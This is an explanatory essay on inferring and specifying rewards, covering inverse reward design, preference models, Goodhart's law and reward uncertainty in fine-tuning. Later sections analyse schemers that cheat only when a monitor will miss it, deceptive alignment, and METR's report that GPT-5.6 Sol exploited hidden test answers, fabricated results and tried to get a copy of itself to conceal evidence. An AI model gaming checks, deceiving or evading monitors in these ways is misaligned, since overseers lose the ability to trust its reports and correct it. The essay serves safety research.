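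In the harder tests, each cell had no terrain label, only 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When she fitted a linear reward directly to 1,000 sampled readings, the posterior helped about as much as in the simple tests. Every method did much worse when she instead trained a classifier to sort cells into the three known types and assigned her points to its output, because the classifier could easily label some lava cell as the target.

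These results show that the inference can work, but the conditions were favourable. The experiments did not include human designers, whose mistakes may be systematic, and the rewards were linear in the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method will fail if no hypothesis is close to the true reward, which might happen if the robot described terrain by its colour values. They also chose their planning method by comparing several on the two simple tests, which probably inflates the results on those tests.

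### Where the caution comes from

The design environment had no lava, so no proxy could have led the robot onto any, and the designer's weight on lava contributes nothing to V. The likelihood is therefore the same for every lava weight, and the posterior for that weight equals the prior, as long as the prior treats it as independent of the other weights.

Suppose a robot can go round a patch of lava, which is worth 0, or take a shortcut across it, which is worth 2 points plus the lava weight. If the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10 and 0, crossing has an expected value of 2 − 5 = −3, so it goes round. If it assigns equal probability to −10 and +10, crossing has an expected value of 2 + 0 = +2, so it crosses.

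| Weights thought equally likely | Crossing, on average | Crossing, at worst | Asking first, at a cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 and 0 | −3 | −8 | 0.5 |
| −10 and +10 | +2 | −8 | 5.5 |

A robot whose symmetric prior represents its ignorance about lava behaves just like a literal robot whose proxy gives lava a weight of 0. This is because, as the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* explains, maximising the expected reward under a distribution over reward functions is the same as maximising the average reward function, so the spread of the distribution makes no difference.

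The robots in the experiments avoided lava because they planned for the worst case. They drew a sample of weights from the posterior and judged each step by the least favourable weights in the sample. Under this rule, crossing the lava is worth −8 with either prior. So caution has to come from a prior under which unfamiliar things are bad on average, or from risk aversion added to the Bayesian calculation.

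Added risk aversion has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it would avoid unfamiliar lava. A worst-case planner also needs a reference point. If one route is defined to have zero reward, the robot will leave it only for a route that is better under every sampled weight. In their comparison, the best reference point was the robot's average behaviour in the training environment. This suits test maps that resemble the training map but may not suit others.

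They expected asking the designer to work better, and the last column of the table shows why. A robot that asks can cross the lava when it is harmless and otherwise go round. But it should only ask when the answer could change what it does. If the possible weights were −10 and −5, it would go round either way. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this distinction to choose questions. A method designed to learn the reward precisely may ask for details of states the robot already knows to avoid, which a method designed to improve the robot's behaviour doesn't need.

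### When to follow the proxy literally

A robot that maximises expected reward can follow the proxy as a fair approximation whenever the proxy ranks the available options in the same order as the posterior average reward. This is likely if the designer is competent and the new situation involves the same trade-offs as the situations she checked. For example, a robot tuned on maps of grass and dirt can take its proxy literally on another map of grass and dirt.

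The approximation fails for features that never appeared in the design environment or that always appeared together. The two sensors agreed throughout training, for example, so a reward based on either would have produced the same behaviour, and the robot can't tell which one the designer meant. Suppose the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, and a cell looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that gives both readings equal weight values the cell at 0.4, so even without added risk aversion it prefers an equally distant cell that both sensors identify as the target. Averaging over the posterior gives some protection here because the hypotheses agree about the safer option, whereas in the symmetric lava case they cancel out.

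All this requires the robot to know which situations the designer considered. If she did test the robot near lava and chose to give lava no penalty, the same proxy is good evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

A written reward is only one kind of evidence about what people want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds as choices. To interpret one, a robot needs the set of options the person had and a "grounding", which translates each option into robot behaviour. It then assumes that

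P(choice c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum over options c′ of exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. The formula for proxies is a special case.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route itself |
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | The route itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned motion, smoothly bent by the push |
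| Switches the robot off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Writes a proxy reward | Every proxy she could write | What the robot does with that proxy in the design environment |

Even the state of a room can be evidence, since shoes lined up by the door suggest that somebody cares about tidiness.

Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options a person chose from are unstated, the robot may get them wrong. Suppose the owner of a robot either likes what it is doing (+2) or dislikes it (−2), with equal probability, and stopping it is worth 0. With β = 1, if she chooses to leave it running, the robot should be 88% sure that she approves. If she was out of the house, she had no choice to make, and the probability should stay at 50%. A robot that doesn't know she was out will wrongly raise it to 88%.

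Jeon and colleagues assume that a person's choices come within a certain distance of the best reward on average, and are otherwise as random as possible. From this they derive that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward. The resulting model describes careless people better than biased ones, because it doesn't account for errors that consistently favour one option.

### The loss for human comparisons

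Comparisons are the usual source of the learnt rewards used in fine-tuning. With two answers A and B, the formula becomes

P(A preferred | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

which is the Bradley–Terry model. Setting β to 1 and taking minus the logarithm, as in the earlier derivations, gives the loss for one comparison in which a rater preferred A:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Developers train a reward model to minimise the total loss over all comparisons. Again, adding up the losses assumes that the comparisons are independent, and the total leaves out the prior.

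If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, the loss is 0.13 when the rater picks A and 2.13 when she picks B. If raters prefer A in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is log 3, or about 1.1. If they prefer A in all 100, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference fits best. The loss depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

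The loss treats consistency among raters as strength of preference. Suppose two answers are identical except that B has a spelling mistake, and 99% of raters prefer A. The fitted reward difference is log 99, or about 4.6, even though the raters may not care much about the mistake. The difference between a helpful answer and a useless one could be smaller if raters find it harder to judge. The derivation rules this out by assuming the same β for every comparison, so that raters are inconsistent only when two answers are nearly equal in worth.

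### Separating preferences from irrationality

The sign of β is an assumption too. Reversing the sign of β and of every reward gives the same probabilities, so no number of comparisons can show whether raters tend to choose what they want or what they don't want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general.

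They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects them. Take a man who always walks round a lawn and never across it. Among the explanations that fit perfectly are:

- He dislikes walking on grass and plans well.
- He loves walking on grass and always does the opposite of what he wants.
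- He wants nothing, and walks that way by habit.
- His only desire at each moment is to do exactly what he then does.

Each gives his behaviour a probability of 1, so the posterior equals the prior. Watching him in other situations doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. This differs from the more familiar ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour, which observers can mostly resolve by watching a rational person in enough environments.

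If a robot can't rule out either a reward function R or its negative, it can't rule out regret of at least half the gap between the best and worst possible results under R. However the robot behaves, its regret under R and its regret under −R add up to that gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a prior favouring simplicity also favours the strange explanations over the realistic one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and "he does this by habit" needs hardly anything more. A realistic account must also specify how strong each bias is, for example how much more an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. If this takes 100 extra bits, and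 the prior halves with every bit, the prior odds are 2^100 to 1 against the realistic account. The prior also barely separates a realistic account from its opposite, because putting a minus sign on the planner and another on the reward turns one into the other.

The proof that strange explanations are simple holds for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. The claim that realistic explanations are much longer is a conjecture, though it seems plausible. The evidence offered for it is that people disagree about what is rational and change their minds when somebody reorders the questions.

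Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, will determine the rest. They describe one early attempt as promising, in which researchers started with a model of a nearly rational planner and let it adapt to fit someone with systematic biases.

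This response seems right, because the result rules out inferring preferences from behaviour alone, but not inferring them with assumptions that the designer states and defends. She can also make weaker assumptions if she knows how the behaviour arose. *IR³* (2026) infers a reward from the difference between a fine-tuned language model and the original, assuming that training reached the best policy for a penalised reward. Several rewards still fit the same policy, as the paper acknowledges, but knowing how the model was trained rules out the possibility that it was trying to score badly. The remaining risk is that training stopped short of the best policy, and the method would then attribute a training error to the reward.

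### Whether a Bayesian can over-optimise a proxy

A reasonable proxy can still fail if a system optimises it too hard. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this problem as using a metric to such an extent that further optimisation is useless or harmful. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 plans. Each plan's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each plan's error is zero on average, but the plan with the highest score will usually have a large positive error. On average, that plan's score is about 4.6, while its true value is about 2.3.

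*AISC team report*, by a team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, explains why an ideal Bayesian would avoid the disappointment. She ranks plans by their expected true value given the scores. In this example she halves every score, so she expects 2.3 from the best plan and gets 2.3 on average. (She also picks the same plan as before, because halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged.)

The correction changes the choice when errors are occasionally huge. Suppose the error in a score usually has a standard deviation of 1, but the standard deviation is 10 when the score is faulty. The robot chooses between a plan that scores 3 and one that scores 6.

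| Probability given to a faulty score | Expected true value, score of 3 | Expected true value, score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.32 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| 0.01% | 1.50 | 2.74 |

If one score in ten is faulty, the robot should choose the plan with the lower score, because a score of 6 is almost certainly a fault. The team found the same pattern in simulations with heavy-tailed errors, where the expected true value rose with the proxy and then fell back towards the prior average. But a robot that assumes a fault rate of 0.01% when the actual rate is 10% will choose the plan that scores 6, expecting a true value of 2.74 but getting 0.09 on average.

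So the immunity depends on a part of the prior that is hard to check. About 300 scores without a fault make a fault rate of 1% implausible, but it takes about 30,000 to do the same for 0.01%. The more plans a robot searches, the more extreme the best score will be, and the less experience anyone has of scores like it. The team calls the result a second-level Goodhart's law, because a robot that maximises expected value under an estimated prior is again maximising a proxy, this time for expected value under the ideal prior. Adding a distribution over priors creates the same problem for that distribution.

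Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that mixing several imperfect reward functions can help much, since the mixture is also imperfect. Including the true reward function in the mixture isn't enough either. If it has a probability of 30%, a plan worth −10 by that function and +5 by all the others has an expected value of +0.5, so the robot will prefer it to doing nothing. Demski also questions whether people have a true utility function that a set of hypotheses could contain.

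One reply in the discussion is that such sacrifices are attractive only if utility grows roughly in proportion to resources. Suppose a robot has 100 units of metal and thinks its owner is equally likely to want paperclips or staples. If utility is the number of items, making only paperclips is as good as splitting the metal, and better if switching between products loses any efficiency. If utility is the square root of the number, making only paperclips gives an average of 5, while splitting the metal gives 7.1. This answers the objection for values under which lacking any one ingredient is very bad. But the robot splits the metal only because somebody told it that values have this shape. Demski accepts that such information helps but leaves open whether it can solve the problem completely.

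### How much a safe reward must specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can forbid this trick once she has seen it, but she cannot forbid every such trick in advance.

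They prove a lower bound:

bits of information ≥ (1 / a) × KL(t, b)

The number t is the lowest acceptable average reward, and b is slightly above the average true reward from maximising a function unrelated to what the designer wants. KL(t, b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and b. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these probabilities. If a is small, the proxy must identify many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

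With t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme values in mind. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

They also assume that rewards are independent, so an agent that learns how bad one blackout is learns nothing about how bad the next would be. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People's values have much more structure than that, so the theorem identifies a danger without showing how large it is in practice.

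The bound applies to any fixed reward function, including a posterior average that a robot calculates only from what its designer told it. It does not cover an agent that also treats the present state of the world as evidence of what people want, as with the shoes by the door. In this model, simple or random behaviour is fairly safe, and a capable agent could always choose it. An agent that maximised expected true reward, given everything it knew about its environment, would therefore do at least as well on average, provided, again, that it had the right prior.

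Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting how much the agent optimises the proxy reward. They prove that, however few bits of information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and limit beats the best uninformed behaviour, provided that some of the default policies, which look equally good without that information, turn out better than others. Their limit is a KL penalty for moving away from those defaults, similar to the one used in fine-tuning.

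### Fine-tuning with an uncertain reward

Recent work applies reward uncertainty to language models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for each answer with a distribution. If this is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β is now the strength of the KL penalty, three ways of turning it back into a single score are:

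- Averaging the reward gives μ.
- Averaging the probability of approval, exp(reward/β), gives μ + σ²/2β.
- Letting an imaginary adversary make the distribution worse, at a price, gives μ − σ²/2β.

Suppose β is 1 and two answers both have a mean reward of 1, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. Averaging the reward scores them equally. Averaging approval gives them 1.02 and 3, which favours the answer with the more uncertain reward. The same preference for gambles appeared when a sampler weighted whole runs by the exponential of their reward. With the adversary, the scores are 0.98 and −1. So the calculation that treats fine-tuning as Bayesian inference favours answers with uncertain rewards, and the caution comes from adding an adversary, which doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem.

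The adversary's formula also connects several rules that developers already use with ensembles of separately trained reward models. As β grows, the cautious score approaches the ensemble's average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average gives the exact cautious score when the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, but can go wrong otherwise. If eight of ten models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2, then with β = 0.25 the exact cautious score is −1.6, while the Gaussian formula gives −4.5, which is lower than any model's score.

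*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* is purely theoretical but reviews earlier experiments. Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that cautious ensemble rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year, but noted that the models in an ensemble can share faults, and that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises answers whose internal representations are unusual compared with those of answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and interprets this as avoiding answers with uncertain rewards.

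Each method needs the measured uncertainty to be high where the reward model is wrong. Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%. They also note that the usual comparison data record only which answer won, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference can receive the same label. They suggest collecting the raters' confidence and training on it with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. That would improve the estimates for the kinds of answer that raters have seen. But ten reward models trained on the same comparisons might all give the same high score to an unfamiliar kind of answer, and the measured uncertainty would then be almost zero.

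## Checking whether scoring behaviour settles what a system learns

Even a reward that closely approximates what its designer wants may not determine what a system learns from it. When a reward depends only on behaviour, all policies that behave alike in training earn the same score, and some of them may behave very differently later.

### Two policies with the same score

Imagine a coding agent that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests. One policy writes the program the user asked for, and another does whatever scores well. We can treat training as inference over policies by using the formula for penalised fine-tuning, which multiplies each policy's prior weight by its exponentiated reward, with β = 1. Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the first policy.

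If the two policies act alike in 1,000 episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task), the odds are still 9 to 1, and a million more such episodes would not change them. But suppose the tests are faulty in 10 of the 1,000 episodes, and the second policy exploits each fault for one extra unit of reward. Its weight grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, relative to the first policy's.

| Faults exploited | Odds, "does the task" to "does whatever scores well" |
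|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.2 |
| 10 | 1 to 2,400 |

In this model the odds depend only on the number of exploited faults, so a scorer that errs a tenth as often produces the same odds after ten times as many episodes. If there are no faults, the prior alone determines the odds. The designer cannot use the derivation of her reward to choose between policies that earn the same reward, because the derivation ranks policies only by the reward they earn.

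Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several other policies that could tie for the highest score. One system might seek a high total reward for the episode. Another might seek a high return on each action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose an agent can earn 1 now or 1.5 at the next step, and each step of delay halves a reward's weight. Waiting gives the higher total reward (1.5 against 1) but the lower return (0.75 against 1). But language model developers usually give a single reward at the end of an episode, and in that case these two systems behave identically. A schemer, which performs well in training only because this serves some long-term goal, could also earn the same score.

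Redwood Research suggests that "implicit priors" determine which of these policies emerges. For example, a schemer has to be ready to stop behaving well when good behaviour no longer serves its goal, and this extra reasoning might weaken if it is never used in training. The argument is theoretical, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that systems of these kinds will arise.

### What reward does during training

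Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network according to what that network did and how it scored, rather than comparing a list of policies. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward therefore shapes a system's internal computations and is usually not what the system ends up pursuing.

Turner's example is an agent whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The agent may later discover that the button causes these changes, but its training hasn't reinforced thoughts about the button, so Turner sees no reason for it to want to press it. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can have only one, and he doubts that training usually produces such an agent. His argument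 covers policy-gradient methods, which include the common ways of fine-tuning language models with rewards.

This matters for the two-policy example because the exponential formula includes the reward a policy would earn whether or not the agent tries it. Suppose the agent must press a button to exploit the faults, and it presses that button once in a million episodes. In 1,000 episodes it will almost certainly never press the button, so the extra reward won't affect its training. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the best policy, but only if the agent explores enough. Turner remarks that if such theorems applied to people, learning would force them to travel across the world for a drug they had never tried.

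He also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce systems that seek it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for high reward. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet few people make that their aim.

In the comments on Turner's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that a trained policy may not purely optimise anything. But he expects that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions that will lead to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach over time. Limited exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

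Byrnes replied that the match only has to hold early on, because an agent that has come to like the task might then avoid situations that would change what it likes. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found this plausible if reward and task diverge only in extreme cases, such as when the agent seizes control of its reward. He found it less plausible if they always differ slightly, because a system that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by predicting what the rater will like. In the two-policy example, an advantage of 0.01 units in each of the 1,000 episodes has the same effect as ten faults worth 1 unit each. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as penalties on large weights, could still favour the policy with the slightly lower reward.

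Turner's argument is therefore strongest for flaws the agent never encounters, and weakest for small ones it encounters all the time. Christiano has also defended reasoning from scores more generally. He argues that if training selects policies for low loss across a broad range of environments, there is some reason to expect low loss in other environments too. He doesn't treat this as a guarantee. He thinks gradient descent could plausibly find a system that reasons explicitly about how to get a low loss, or one that nobody could describe as pursuing goals.

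### Whether the difficulty lies in realisability

Bayesian assumptions can turn Christiano's argument into a guarantee. Suppose losses are never negative and a system's average loss over environments drawn from a prior is ε. An environment with prior probability p contributes p times its loss to that average, so its loss is at most ε/p. If the average loss is 0.001, the loss in an environment with a probability of 1% is at most 0.1. For an environment with a probability of one in a million, the limit is 1,000, which is useless if losses run from 0 to 1.

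Vanessa Kosoy relied on a guarantee of this kind in an exchange with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. He had asked her to compare two systems that both search for the action with the highest expected utility and differ only in their utility functions. The aligned system's utility function has to contain everything the designers want, while the deceptive system can have almost any simple goal, because it will behave well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. If each extra bit halves the prior and the aligned goal takes 20 more bits to write down, the odds start at about a million to one against the aligned system. Training doesn't change those odds as long as both systems behave well in it.

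Kosoy disputed the difference in complexity. She said that the objective in her proposal was not complicated, and that a deceptive system would need all the knowledge required to earn good rewards anyway. Hubinger still thought a reward people would be happy with would be much harder to specify than an arbitrary goal.

Kosoy's main reply was that a deceptive system must be able to detect when training is over. In her proposal, training draws environments from the prior, and the real environment is assumed to be another draw from the same prior. The system then can't distinguish training from deployment, so it has no safe moment to turn on its designers. Hubinger said it would probably be impossible to keep a competitive system from distinguishing them. Kosoy answered that the weak point was then realisability, not the gap between deep learning and Bayesian inference.

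Hubinger disagreed at first, because he took realisability to mean only that the true model has some prior probability. That would not help if training settles on the most probable model and a deceptive model is more probable than the true one. He thinks that picking the most probable model describes gradient descent better than averaging over the posterior does. Kosoy explained that she meant the stronger assumption, under which the guarantee depends on how much prior probability the true environment has. Hubinger agreed that realisability in this sense was the difficulty, but he seriously questioned whether the assumption could apply in practice.

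His doubt seems justified. A deployed system will see dates, news and software newer than anything in its training, and an environment with them may have had a tiny probability under the designer's prior. If a system behaves disastrously in one environment with a probability of one in a million and perfectly in all others, its average loss on a scale from 0 to 1 is only a millionth. No realistic number of tests on randomly drawn environments would reliably reveal the failure.

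### Cheating only when nobody will notice

Steven Byrnes expects the scorer's errors to favour policies that scheme. By scheming he means feigning cooperation while looking for a chance to escape control or do something equally dangerous. A system counts as a schemer even if it never finds such a chance. In July 2025 he argued that rewards based only on visible behaviour will eventually produce schemers, because a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. His *Reward Function Design* restates the argument.

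Suppose the coding agent has 20 chances to cheat. Each time it cheats, this adds 1 unit of reward if the monitor misses it and subtracts 2 if the monitor catches it. The table applies the exponential formula to three policies, with invented prior weights.

| Policy | Before training | If the monitor catches 10 of 20 | If the monitor catches 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheats | 90% | 0.4% | 92% |
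| Always cheats | 9% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Cheats only when the monitor will miss it | 1% | 99.6% | 8% |

The penalties remove the policy that always cheats but leave the one that cheats selectively. Byrnes doubts that honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, would do much better. A prisoner who has been caught and punished several times still wants to escape, and he will leave if he finds the guards gone and the gate open. Byrnes also doubts that training will prefer "never cheat" because it is the simpler rule. Simplicity can break a tie only when there is no evidence either way, he argues, and here training has rewarded undetected cheating.

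One critic objected that an imperfect monitor is good enough if the system can't exploit it systematically. In the table, the selective policy can predict which attempts the monitor will miss. A system that can't predict this would have to cheat blindly or not at all. But if it can, a better monitor only delays the problem. With ten times as many chances and the same 90% detection rate, there would be 20 misses, and the selective policy would again have almost all the weight.

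Byrnes replied that he was making a narrower claim, about what a system would do if it were sure of getting away with it. Whether it will ever be sure is a separate question, which matters more to someone deciding whether to use the system.

The critic also pointed out that training rewards what a system did over a short period, so it should reinforce only schemes that earn reward within that time. Byrnes answered that people's plans have no such limit, giving the example of his ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. He was thinking mainly of future systems that learn and plan roughly as the brain does. He extends the argument to language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, which he says isn't yet true. Byrnes also accepts that reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy in a complex environment. He gives good reason to think that selective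 cheating would earn more reward, but his "will eventually" claim also depends on training finding that strategy.

### A measurement that depends on what counts as cheating

Tests of a capable model show how much a scorer's errors can matter. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR usually summarises the results as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

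GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software for running agents. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, adds that OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that the model cheated and fabricated research results.

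| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tasks are reliable |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows. The standard rule may give too low a figure, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success probably gives too high a figure, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

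The result shows that a model that can find flaws in a scorer may encounter them often. It doesn't show what the model had learnt to pursue. Either a narrow habit of looking for hidden answers or a general drive for high scores could produce this behaviour. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Redwood Research suspects narrow habits are less dangerous because they depend more on familiar circumstances.

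METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, since OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch something worse. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learnt to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If concealment works perfectly, a clean record is equally likely from an honest model and from one that hides its cheating, so the record shouldn't change the odds between them. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

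In November 2026, METR updated its time horizons using much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In METR's post about the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

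### Rewards and feedback that depend on reasoning

If behaviour alone can't separate two policies, a designer can try to score what happens inside the system. Byrnes takes human social instincts as his model. Most people would refuse to harm distant strangers for a trivial benefit, even if nobody could find out. He thinks they refuse because the brain's reward system responds to thoughts as well as events. For example, people feel a little pride whenever they imagine how their friends would see them, so they can earn or lose this reward even when alone.

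*Reward Function Design* explains the mechanism with a spider. If the reward function penalises an animal only when a spider is in view, the animal will learn to shut its eyes, much as the cleaning robot learnt to cover its camera. If the reward function also responds to the belief that a spider is nearby, shutting its eyes doesn't help. This resembles Hibbard's proposal to calculate rewards from an agent's beliefs, and it has the same weakness, because something has to read those beliefs correctly. One reader objected that a system could learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity the reward function relies on. Byrnes partly agrees. He notes that curiosity rewards also depend on a system's internal state and that his pessimistic argument still applies to them. He offers a research direction rather than a finished design.

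In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski makes a more general case for feedback on reasoning. He starts from the premise that no loss function is perfect, including any loss used to learn a better one. People can often tell that a way of thinking is wrong without being able to write down a utility function that explains why. He therefore wants them to be able to criticise a pattern of reasoning directly, which he calls process-level feedback.

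A simple Bayesian version would let a person inspect hypotheses and rule out the bad ones. Demski considers this far too weak, because rejecting one hypothesis teaches the system nothing about similar ones. Suppose half of 1,000 equally probable hypotheses are dangerous, and a reviewer finds and rejects 20 of the dangerous ones. The dangerous share falls only from 50% to 49%. A second layer of hypotheses could learn what the rejected ones have in common and apply it to the rest, but that layer might contain dangerous hypotheses that nobody checks. Demski wants feedback to reach the whole process, including the part that interprets feedback.

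This is hard to reconcile with Bayes' theorem. If hypotheses B and C predict an observation equally well, the observation should leave the odds between them unchanged. But suppose hypothesis A predicted it better, and A also implies that B is the product of bad reasoning. Greater confidence in A should then count against B, which would change the odds between B and C. Demski says it is unclear how such updates should work. One reader suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and modifies the system, including the component itself, but worried that it might remove its own ability to make good changes. The proposal also assumes that people can read a system's reasoning. Demski says he is designing what one would want if tools for reading it already existed.

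Language models that write out their reasoning before answering offer a rough substitute. Suppose a reviewer of the coding agent's reasoning raises an alarm 60% of the time if the agent is pursuing a high score and 40% of the time if it is just doing the task. Ten independent reviews without an alarm would raise the odds that it is doing the task from 9:1 to about 520:1. But if developers penalise every alarm until neither kind of agent triggers one, ten reviews without an alarm leave the odds at 9:1. METR credits OpenAI for not training against its models' written reasoning, because such training puts pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

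## Checking predictions that affect outcomes and agents that are copied

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting what she believes. The proof assumes that her report has no effect on the event and that each event adds one score to the total. If the report changes the event, an inaccurate forecast can have the lowest expected loss. If one event produces several scores, the best forecast can depend on how we combine them.

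### A forecast that lowers its own loss

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecaster's probability that the town's only petrol station will run out of fuel before the weekend. Drivers who read a high figure fill up early. If she reports p, the station runs out with probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

The only report that equals the probability it produces is 1/3, because 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3. The newspaper uses the Brier score, and the table splits the expected score into the squared error of the report, (p − f)², and the unpredictability of the event, f(1 − f).

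| Report | Probability of running out | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 60% | 44% | 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.272 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The expected score simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0. The forecaster does best by announcing that the station cannot run out, even though it has a one in five chance of running out after that forecast.

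*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) divides every proper score into a divergence between forecast and truth and an entropy that measures how unpredictable the event is. The proof of properness assumes that the forecaster cannot change the entropy, which is false when the forecast affects the event. Here the divergence is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. It is smallest at a forecast of 1/3, so a small change in the forecast barely increases it. Lowering the forecast to 30% adds 0.0004 to the divergence but lowers the entropy by 0.0046.

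Log loss has the same weakness. It rules out a report of 0, which would risk an infinite loss, but a report of about 18% minimizes the expected loss, even though the station then runs out about 27% of the time.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) applies the idea widely, even to people who slightly change their details to get a different decision from an algorithm.

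The main results for scoring rules come from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a report that comes true a fixed point, and prove that every strictly proper rule has cases where the only fixed point is not the best report. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reports affect events, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

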